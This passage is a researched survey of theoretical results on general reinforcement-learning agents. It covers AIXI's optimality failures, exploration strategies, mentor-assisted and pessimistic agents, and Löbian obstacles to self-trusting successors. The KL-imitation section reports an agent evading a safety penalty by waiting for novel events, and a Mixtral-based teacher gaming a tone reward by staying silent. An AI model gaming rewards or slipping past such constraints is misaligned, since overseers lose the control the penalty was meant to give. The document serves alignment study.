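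Whether a deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal also depends on the discount function. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step t places about half of the remaining weight after step 2t. To rule out a hidden reward, it would sometimes have to explore from step t to step 2t. Repeating this would take up a fixed share of its time, so the average gap would not go to zero. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal with this discount function.

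Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. A Bayesian agent explores only while it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, so it may settle for a policy that is not the best. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but not necessarily those of other policies.

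### Six definitions of optimality

In 2015, Leike and Hutter reviewed six definitions of optimality for agents that may face any computable environment.

| Definition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in that environment | The designer must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
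| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest Legg-Hutter score | Depends on the universal machine |
| Self-optimisation | The gap to the best value goes to zero on every infinite history | No policy has it in this class |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap goes to zero on the histories the policy produces | No deterministic policy has it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average gap goes to zero | An agent called BayesExp has it, but AIXI does not |

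*Universal Intelligence* had cited a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, including in bandit problems (choices among slot machines) and many Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. This self-optimisation theorem applies when the agent's prior covers a suitable restricted class of environments, but not when it covers all computable environments. In that case, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a poor slot machine forever.

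Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. They still thought it might serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of universal machine. They also doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap. The best policy left to the agent is then easy to find, even though it earns very little.

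### Adding exploration

The dogmatic prior misleads AIXI because AIXI never tests it. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, follows the Bayesian policy most of the time but spends some periods taking the actions it expects to be most informative. In every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable, averaged over time, goes to zero, whichever universal machine defines its prior. This guarantee requires the agent's planning horizon to grow more slowly than its age. Leike and Hutter warn that it also takes excessive exploration, including actions that BayesExp itself expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward.

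Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores in a different way. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments as follows:

1. Choose an environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the discount weight.
3. Update the probabilities on what happened, and repeat.

They proved that the expected gap between the value of this policy and the best value goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. So the probability that the agent falls short of the best value by more than any fixed margin also goes to zero. The policy has to make random choices, because for a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment the result would amount to strong asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter had ruled out.

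With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the part of the prior outside H. Some of these draws lead the agent to depart from π. If it then receives any reward, it has refuted H, which predicted a reward of 0 forever. AIXI could also depart from π, but it never would because it expects to lose almost all its reward by doing so.

Thompson sampling never stops making occasional mistakes. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the agent can earn 0.5 at every step but must sometimes check whether two unusual actions in a row have started to lead to a higher reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, each check creates a gap of at least 0.045, and the agent never stops checking. This version of Thompson sampling is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, since neither that condition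 nor theirs implies the other.

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines, of which the first pays 0.99, one unknown machine pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with a suitable discount factor stays with the first machine and loses 10 over 1,000 steps compared with the best policy. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. Thompson sampling will do better in the end, but its guarantee doesn't cover the first 1,000 steps. Leike and colleagues think that no definite rate of convergence is possible for such broad classes without further assumptions.

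If the agent can always recover from its mistakes and the discount function meets some technical conditions, Thompson sampling's regret also provably grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

These proofs show that a policy is good in a sense that does not depend on the prior, but for the class of all computable environments, they apply to agents that no one can run exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version of BayesExp that is limit computable, so a program's guesses can at least converge to its actions. For a smaller class, Lattimore and Hutter's policy can run on a computer with a random number generator if a program can list the environments in the class and compute each one. One such class contains all deterministic worlds with finitely many states and fractional rewards. The guarantee still includes no bound on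 how long the agent may take to learn.

### Choosing a natural prior

Another response is to rule out strange universal machines. The machines that produce the bad priors seem contrived, but it is hard to define a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight each machine by how easily other machines could simulate it, but he found that the stable set of weights this required does not exist.

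One could instead require short translations between the chosen machine and a standard one, though someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculated the translation lengths for the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run a program written for the standard machine. The length of the translation in the other direction depends mainly on the standard machine and the complexity of π, so it can also be short if π is simple. A seven-bit change would allow Solomonoff's predictor only a small number of additional errors, but it can determine AIXI's behaviour for its entire life.

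Leike and Hutter also mention a proposal by Legg and Veness to use a "symmetric" prior, which gives a random policy a score of 1/2. One way is to give every environment the same weight as a copy with its rewards inverted. This removes the problem in the heaven-and-hell example, because the copy sends the agent to heaven for the opposite action. But such a prior can still be dogmatic. An environment could give a reward of 1 at the first step and only then start punishing departures from π. Its inverted copy gives 0 at the first step, so an agent that receives a 1 can rule out the copy, and nothing then offsets the punishment.

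*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights. On this view, finding a natural machine would not explain why simple environments should count for more.

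*From AGI to ASI* (2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. It specifies that AIXI has the highest expected reward on average under the universal prior, not in every environment. It also accepts that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would help with environments like those the agent has already met. But no amount of data gathered while following π would correct a dogmatic prior, so the data would also have to show what happens when an agent acts differently.

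### Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI has another problem as a model of real agents. It considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider an environment that contains itself or another AIXI. A performance guarantee proved for all computable environments therefore does not apply when two AIXI agents interact, since each is part of the other's environment.

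Reflective AIXI avoids this mismatch. As *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains, this agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its prior can include the true environment even when that environment contains similar agents. Another variant, Self-AIXI, is also uncertain about its own policy and has to predict its own actions. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and it is unclear how it would handle an opportunity to improve itself.

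*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework for multiple learning agents that must predict one another. It repeats the warning that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and it cites Thompson sampling as a remedy. Letting an agent model itself makes guarantees possible in more environments, but it does not remove the need to choose a prior or to explore.

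## From 2012: Guarantees for learning agents under added assumptions

Suppose an agent must make an irreversible choice between two doors. In one world, the left door gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door gives 0. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability p loses, on average, a share 1 − p of the available reward in the first world and a share p in the second. One of these shares is always at least one half, so the lowest expected loss a policy can guarantee across both worlds is one half, which it achieves by choosing each door with equal probability.

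Legg's theorem concerned predictors that exist but that a formal system cannot prove to be powerful. In the two-door example, by contrast, no policy does well in both worlds, so stronger axioms or a faster computer would not make it possible to guarantee good performance in both. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of environments to show that an agent's regret may have to grow in proportion to time, even if the agent knows it is in one of only two environments.

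Guarantees for learning agents therefore depend on measuring mistakes only against what the agent can still achieve, assuming that no mistake is permanent, or letting the agent ask someone for help.

### Optimistic agents and the errors their bounds count

In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) give an agent a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment in which it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for that environment. If an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and chooses again from the rest.

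Since the list is finite, the agent eventually stops switching hypotheses. From then on it acts optimally, even if it has settled on a false hypothesis. Its rewards match what the hypothesis predicts, and that prediction is at least as high as what the true environment offers, because the true environment was on the list when the agent chose.

There is also a limit on the number of errors. With M environments and a discount factor of γ, the agent's value falls short of the best by more than ε on at most

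(M − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. If γ is 0.9 and the tolerance is 1% of the highest possible value, this allows about 46 steps for each false environment, or 46,000 steps for a list of 1,000.

In general, any agent's error bound must grow in proportion to the number of possible environments. But Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, improve the bound for environments built from "laws", rules that each predict some features of the next observation. For example, twenty yes-or-no features that never change give about a million possible environments but only 40 laws, one for each value of each feature. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can rule out every environment that contains that law. This lowers the error bound from about 48 million steps to about 920. The agent could settle this easy case by observing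 all the features once, but the bound falls just as much in harder cases with the same numbers of environments and laws.

If the environments are random, a single observation rarely rules one out. The 2012 agent therefore drops an environment when the probability it gives the history is less than z times the highest probability given by any environment. With M environments, the agent has a probability of at least 1 − z(M − 1) of eventually coming within any chosen margin of the best value and staying there. For 1,000 environments and z = 0.00001, this probability is at least 99%. The theorem does not limit how long this takes.

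These agents also have to find the best policy for each environment, which can be impossible in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99999, an agent has to look about 100,000 steps ahead, which Sunehag and Hutter consider infeasible to simulate for every decision. The error bound also grows to about 460,000 steps for each false environment.

The bound holds even in the two-door example, but it is almost useless there because opening the wrong door counts as only one error. As with weak asymptotic optimality, an agent can satisfy the bound by falling into a trap. Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that achieves "subsequent optimality" by destroying itself, and they warn that error bounds do not directly guarantee good performance.

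Sunehag and Hutter therefore also require the agent to choose rationally, which they define with axioms about bets. Under the strict axioms, the agent must act on a single probability distribution, as a Bayesian does. Looser axioms allow it to hold several distributions and accept a bet if any of them gives the bet a positive expected payoff. An agent may then accept either side of the same bet. They defend this by arguing that an agent may learn the outcomes of only the bets it accepts, and that what it learns early can be useful later.

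For example, suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3. The looser axioms rule out the second option, since its best case is worse than the first option's worst case. An agent that explores whatever it is most uncertain about would choose the second option because its range is wider. The looser axioms allow a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85, because it might turn out best. A Bayesian who considers all returns in each range equally likely would reject the third option, since its average is 0.525 and the first option's is 0.75.

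Optimism can also make up for AIXI's lack of exploration. Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI's value approaches the best possible value if its prior gives the true environment some weight and if, from some point on, AIXI never expects less than the true environment offers. The dogmatic prior violates the second condition because it makes AIXI expect almost nothing from a change of policy. A designer who does not know the true environment cannot easily check that condition. An agent with several priors needs only one of them to be optimistic enough at any given time.

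But an optimistic agent can do badly when mistakes are permanent. If a third door gives a reward of 0.9 per step forever in both worlds, the optimistic agent still opens one of the first two, since either might give 1. If the two worlds are equally likely, it has an even chance of getting nothing. An agent that maximises its worst-case reward takes the third door and gets only 0.1 less per step than the best door would give.

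### Assuming that the agent can recover

If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a guarantee can cover all its losses, including those it incurs while learning. Leike and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind, that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time. For example, if regret equaled the square root of the number of steps, it would be 1,000 points after a million steps, or a thousandth of a point per step. The two-door example violates the assumption because an agent that opens the wrong door can never make up the loss.

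Other bounds divide time into episodes. In some, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, as a board game does. In others, the bound compares the agent in each episode with the best policy from the state its earlier behaviour led to. Under the second kind of bound, an agent that falls into a trap in the third episode adds no regret from the fourth episode on. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

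That may be acceptable in a simulator. Kosoy gives surgery, rescue work and control of an expensive spaceship as examples where it is not, if no simulation is accurate enough to train the agent reliably.

### Why enough exploration is eventually fatal

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but their proof did not cover policies that sometimes act at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that has this property if its planning horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. It is still unknown whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can have the same guarantee.

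The guarantee requires a dangerous amount of exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, shows that an agent with this guarantee must "try everything" infinitely often. As in Lattimore and Hutter's example with the actions Up and Down, an agent that stopped trying some sequence of actions would never find out if that sequence later became rewarding.

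Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If each attempt near a cliff carries a one in a thousand chance of destruction, for example, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated, except in cases such as a chess program that never had the means to do so.

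For strongly optimal agents, the theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a "heaven" of near-maximal reward forever, where it could safely stop exploring. Without this assumption, the result still holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens. An agent can escape the result by exploring for only a limited time, but it then gives up the guarantee. In a forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concludes that "exploration isn't safe" and that a person or another trusted party should do it instead.

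### An adviser who avoids the traps

Kosoy turns this idea into a regret bound. The agent can delegate any action to an adviser, and it then sees what the adviser did and what followed. The adviser must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state it never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and it takes a best long-run action with probability greater than ε.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. In the two-door example, there are two hypotheses. In one, the left door gives the reward and the adviser opens it, and in the other, the same is true of the right door. The agent delegates once, sees which door the adviser opens, and learns which hypothesis is true without losing any reward.

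For larger problems, the algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis as in Thompson sampling and adopt its best policy.
2. Before each action, check every remaining hypothesis. Take the action if the adviser might take it under all of them, and otherwise delegate.
3. Update the probabilities and discard any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

A sane adviser takes only safe actions, so any action that passes the check in step 2 is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent might discard the true hypothesis by mistake, and the bound accounts for this.

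Always delegating would also avoid traps, but it would not give a useful regret bound. With slot machines, for example, no choice has permanent effects, so even an adviser who chooses at random can count as sane, and the agent has to learn to do better than that adviser.

Let H be 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Kosoy proves that the regret, as a share of the maximum reward, is at most a constant times

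(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) / H)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and τ measures the cost of mistakes that are not fatal. If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on regret falls to a tenth. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold, so the adviser handles a much smaller share of the decisions.

The bound can still be too loose to be useful. If we ignore the constant, then with ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 10, the bound falls to 0.1 only when H is about 3 trillion. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes the required H more than 64 times larger. The agent may do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

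The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must tune the algorithm to the discount factor in advance. It also requires the adviser to be sane in every state, including states that no human adviser has ever faced. The theorem shows that the agent does well if the adviser is sane, but whether a particular surgeon or pilot is sane in this sense is an empirical question.

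### Pessimism about events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent has a countable list of world-models, which may include every computable environment and must include the true one. A mentor can act on the agent's behalf.

At each step, the agent selects world-models from most to least probable until together they have more than a fraction β of the total probability. It then finds the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. With β = 0.95, for example, it ignores only the least likely models, which together have less than 5% of the probability.

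To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities. It defers if the mentor's policy would get more reward in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero. In the two-door example, the agent defers as long as both worlds are in the set, because each door gives no reward in one of them.

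Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of its asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent may also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives a reward of one half. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

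Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened, such as a catastrophe the designer has not thought of. The argument uses an altered version of the true world-model in which the reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. If β is close enough to 1, the altered model stays in the set the agent considers. Any policy that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

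Unlike AIXI with a dogmatic prior, this agent does not have to avoid a new course of action forever, because the mentor sometimes acts for it and can show that the action is harmless.

Over the agent's whole life, the probability that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true model, and c is the altered model's probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is one in a million, keeping the failure probability to at most 1% requires β to be within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. β can be further from 1 if the agent first watches the mentor long enough to become confident in the true model.

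The designer does not have to describe the event, but some program within the agent's limits on computation must be able to recognise it. The designer cannot calculate c for an event nobody has thought of, and so cannot know exactly which events a given β covers. The theorem does not distinguish catastrophes from welcome novelties, which the agent may also leave to the mentor. If the mentor causes a disaster once, the agent has a precedent for it, and the guarantee no longer covers it.

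Unlike Kosoy's theorem, these results do not limit how much reward the agent loses while learning. Cohen and Hutter say that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. The only finite bounds they know of there are on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. Their algorithm is also impractical unless the list of world-models is very simple.

### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy

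Another approach, which may seem simpler, is to let an agent pursue reward but penalise it for departing from a policy that people already trust. Developers of language models commonly measure this departure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the trusted policy's. The divergence is infinite if the new policy might take an action that the trusted policy never takes.

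In practice, however, the penalty uses a model trained to imitate the trusted policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this can remove the protection. Suppose people never take a dangerous action, but the imitation gives it a 1% chance because there is too little data to rule it out. The people's divergence from the imitation is then only about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people.

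Their main theorem applies to an imitation that uses Bayesian reasoning with a universal prior. For every model of the people's behaviour, the prior also contains one that makes the same predictions until some new event and then predicts reward-seeking actions. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so if the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second model keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second model. It incurs a single penalty of about 20 bits and almost no further penalty, however long it pursues reward.

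More data from trusted people hardly helps, because it rules out switches at events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

They also tested whether a real language model could show a similar effect. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher and received reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The total penalty over a conversation could not exceed 20 nats (about 29 bits). The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then also stayed silent. The scoring model rated each silent reply as neutral, which earned the agent a reward of 0.5.

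The first few silences incurred most of the penalty, and further silence added little to it. Agents with a limit of 10 nats changed in the same direction. A separate language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching as better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

Cohen and colleagues note that this result is bad but not catastrophic. The result shows that an agent can exploit an imitation that does not readily rule out simple behaviour. It does not test their assumption that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator with a universal prior.

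Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it. If three models give one action probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and another action 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do. A limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator then also limits its divergence from the people.

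The designer can make it as likely as desired that the true model always stays among the leading ones. The imitator's requests for help also become rare. The cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the chance of a request can be 10% or higher on only finitely many steps. But nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

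### Regret bounds as a standard for rational agents

Kosoy wants to use regret bounds to define what an intelligent agent is, not only to evaluate particular algorithms. On this approach, a theory should first specify what an agent must achieve and leave open how it works inside. Regret is a natural measure because it is defined directly in terms of reward. An agent designed for low regret may still predict its environment, as Kosoy's delegating agent does, but prediction is then justified only if it improves reward. The definition of a rational agent also cannot include a property that no agent can have, such as low regret in both of the two-door worlds.

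It is hard to decide what to compare the agent with. Ordinary regret compares it with a policy that suits the true environment, so the agent can have regret just because it doesn't know which door gives the reward. Kosoy has suggested comparing it instead with an ideal agent that knows only what the user knows. If the user considers the two worlds equally likely, both doors have an expected reward of 0.5 per step, and an agent that opens either one has no regret. But the user's knowledge limits how good this standard can be.

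Another objection is that most of these bounds require the true environment to be on the agent's list, and the real world is too complicated for anyone to list. Kosoy addresses this with incomplete models, which describe only some regularities and leave the rest open. An agent might learn, for example, that a certain door always gives a reward of at least 0.6, without being able to predict anything else. It can then secure at least 0.6 per step in any environment that fits this model, even the worst one, but it is not guaranteed to find a door that gives a reward of 1.

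Critics of Kosoy's approach also object that regret bounds describe how an agent improves over many attempts, whereas people can sometimes do well on the first attempt by thinking beforehand. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can find good moves by working through possible games, and is limited more by time to think than by lack of experience. The critics argue that a theory of rational agents should explain how such reasoning helps, and that logic may be as important to the theory as prediction.

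Kosoy agrees that agents can benefit from reasoning of this kind, but thinks learning theory can account for it. In one sketch, the agent can run programs on an attached computer for a limited time. It could use spare time to discover that a slow program always gives the same answers as a fast one, and then use the fast one when it has to act. It would learn this from the programs' outputs. Kosoy sees little reason to instead build agents that try to prove theorems about programs.

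## From 2013: Agents that act on proofs, and whether they can trust their own proofs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years studying agents that prove theorems about programs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on "tiling agents", which are agents that can approve successors built to the same design. Their basic agent acts only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal. This rule causes a problem when the action is to build another agent like itself.

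### Why the agent cannot approve its own successor

The agent has a goal and a formal system F. It takes an action only after finding a proof in F that the action achieves the goal, and otherwise does nothing. The action need not be the best one available.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a newer version. Suppose version 1 is considering version 2, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same F. Installing version 2 is an action, so version 1 needs a proof that the file will survive it. It can't check version 2's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general argument:

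1. Version 2's code lets it act only after finding a proof in F that the action leaves the file intact.
2. So for every action that version 2 takes, F proves that the action leaves the file intact.
3. So every action that version 2 takes does leave the file intact.

F can establish the first two steps by analysing the code. The third step requires F to infer that a statement is true because F proves it. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, says that F can prove "if F proves P, then P" only if F already proves P. With □ for "F proves", this is

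□(□P → P) → □P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P". If we add "P is false" to F as an axiom, the larger system can prove that F does not prove P. Adding "P is false" to F creates a contradiction only if F proves P, so the larger system has in effect proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem then implies that the larger system is inconsistent, so F proves P.

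Let P be the statement "erasing the file leaves it intact". To justify the third step for every possible action, F would have to prove "if F proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, F would then prove P, and version 1 itself would be free to erase the file. So if F is consistent and proves that erasing the file does not leave it intact, F cannot justify the third step for every possible action.

The obstacle arises only when the successor's good behaviour depends on its proofs being right, as it may when a Gödel machine replaces its own proof searcher. If version 2 submitted each action with its proof, version 1 could check the proof and would then have a proof of its own, though version 1 would have to stay in charge forever. If version 2's code contains no instruction that writes to the file, F can prove the file safe without assuming that F's theorems are true.

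### Ways around the obstacle

Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple restriction under which a system accepts an update only if it leaves the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged. The system can still improve everything else, and its designers have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that what it proves is true. Milawa, a theorem prover that they discuss, is a little more flexible. It accepts a new proof checker, which can be faster, if the old one has verified that the new one proves nothing the old one could not.

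Another approach is to give version 1 a stronger system than its successor has. If version 1 uses F plus the axiom "whatever F proves is true", it can complete the third step for a version 2 that uses plain F. But version 2 cannot approve a version 3 that also uses F. A designer who wants ten replacements has to start with ten layers of such axioms, and each version has one fewer layer than the last.

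Removing the bottom of the tower would let every version in an endless series trust the next, but Yudkowsky showed in 2013 how this can go wrong. His example is an agent whose goal is that someone presses a button at some point. Version 1 proves that version 2 will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves the job to version 2, which reasons the same way about version 3. No version ever presses the button, even though each has a proof that the goal will be achieved.

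Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a more careful method called model polymorphism, which adds a counter t to both the safety claim and the assumption behind it. Safe(t, v) means version v and any later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. LCA(t) means there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by taking power sets and unions. If one exists, the sets below it form a model of set theory, and everything provable in the ordinary logic is true in that model.

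An update v must come with a proof that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). To show that the original system v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates, one reasons as follows:

1. Assume LCA(t + 1), and suppose that v₀ installs some version v.
2. Since there are t + 1 of these cardinals, there is a model of the logic in which LCA(t) holds.
3. The proof that came with v shows that Safe(t, v) is true in that model, and Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that it means the same thing outside the model.
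4. So v is safe for the remaining t updates. If the designers have already verified the rest of v₀, then v₀ is safe for t + 1.

The conclusion, that LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀), has the same form as the proof required of an update, so v can use the same argument about its own successors. To cover three updates, the argument about v₀ uses three cardinals. The argument about the next version uses two, because one fewer update remains, and so on. Unlike in the tower, every version uses the same rule and the same axioms, and the designer doesn't have to choose the number of updates in advance.

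In return, the designer must assume that LCA(t) holds for every t, which the system cannot prove. Fallenstein and Kumar note that ZFC plus the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinite size, is more than enough for this, and that set theorists often assume such a cardinal exists.

The counter works well for prohibitions, because if some version overwrites the file, it does so after a finite number of updates. It doesn't help with a goal such as pressing a button at some point, because a series of versions that keeps putting it off has not failed after any finite number of updates.

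### An implementation that nobody tried on a self-updating system

Fallenstein and Kumar built their method in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They used two copies of the logic, an "outer" one in which they proved theorems and an "inner" one defined inside it. Kumar and others had already proved that anything provable in the inner logic is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar still needed a link between truth in a model and truth in the outer logic.

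Their software provides this link for each statement separately. It breaks a statement into its parts, builds a model in which each part has its ordinary meaning, and proves that the whole statement means the same in both copies. The outer logic can then prove that if the inner logic proves the statement, the statement is true. The software can produce such a theorem even for a false statement, because the theorem establishes only that the statement would be true if the inner logic proved it. The software has around 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

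This does not contradict Löb's theorem because the outer logic assumes a large cardinal that the inner proof cannot use. Fallenstein and Kumar left a working self-modifying system for future research.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found MIRI's research hard to evaluate and arranged reviews of five of its results. It then recommended a $500,000 grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes one external review of the HOL paper. The reviewer called the work an important milestone and, as far as the reviewer knew, the first general-purpose theorem prover to support a tower of such reasoning of any chosen depth. But the reviewer pointed out that nobody had tried it on a concrete self-updating program, and that it might fail unpredictably at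 scale. The prover also seemed to lack a proof checker that could run inside the logic, which a self-updating program would need.

Two reviewers at Open Philanthropy doubted that the obstacle would matter for real AI systems. Both expected such systems to rely mainly on heuristics or on trained judgement whose reliability is an empirical question. The first thought that probabilistic reasoners could judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use, such as a track record. The second suggested adding axioms for a finite number of successors, or letting an agent improve some of its components as long as they kept certain weak properties. But the first reviewer thought this work would probably be very relevant if people ever did prove strong claims about flexible AI systems.

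### How a valid proof can lead to the worse choice

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that has no successor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the amount of money matters. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) analyse an agent that knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out the value of the bill the agent takes.

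The agent searches for proofs in F of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5, even though the rule looks safe because $5 is less than $10.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

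1. Suppose that F proves P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P or of another statement in which x is greater than y. Either way, the agent takes $5.
3. The environment pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take $10. In ordinary logic, an if-statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if F proves P, then P is true. F can carry out this reasoning itself, because it can analyse both programs.
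6. By Löb's theorem, F proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but it is valid in F. The agent does not take $10, so any statement follows from the assumption that it does. With Searcher, the problem was that F could not prove that a good policy was good, whereas here the agent finds a proof in time and still chooses badly. It needed to know what would happen if it took $10, and the proved statement does not establish that.

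The program treats the two bills differently, since it takes $10 by default, but an agent that treats them alike can fail too. Demski and Garrabrant consider one that looks for any proof of what each bill leads to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better bill. It takes $10 in the simple problem, where the genuine proof is very short. But if someone replaces the environment with a program that behaves the same way and is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer and the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

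A commenter on the forum version of *Embedded Agency* suggested using a relevance logic, in which a false condition does not imply everything, so that the fourth step might fail. Another commenter doubted that an agent could be certain of its own code, and thought an uncertain agent would have reason to keep looking until it found that $10 is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant reply in the text that some uncertainty often isn't enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty can also mislead the agent about the alternative. If an agent goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, it may correctly expect going right to end badly, and so always go left for no good reason.

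### Forcing the agent to stay unsure of its choice

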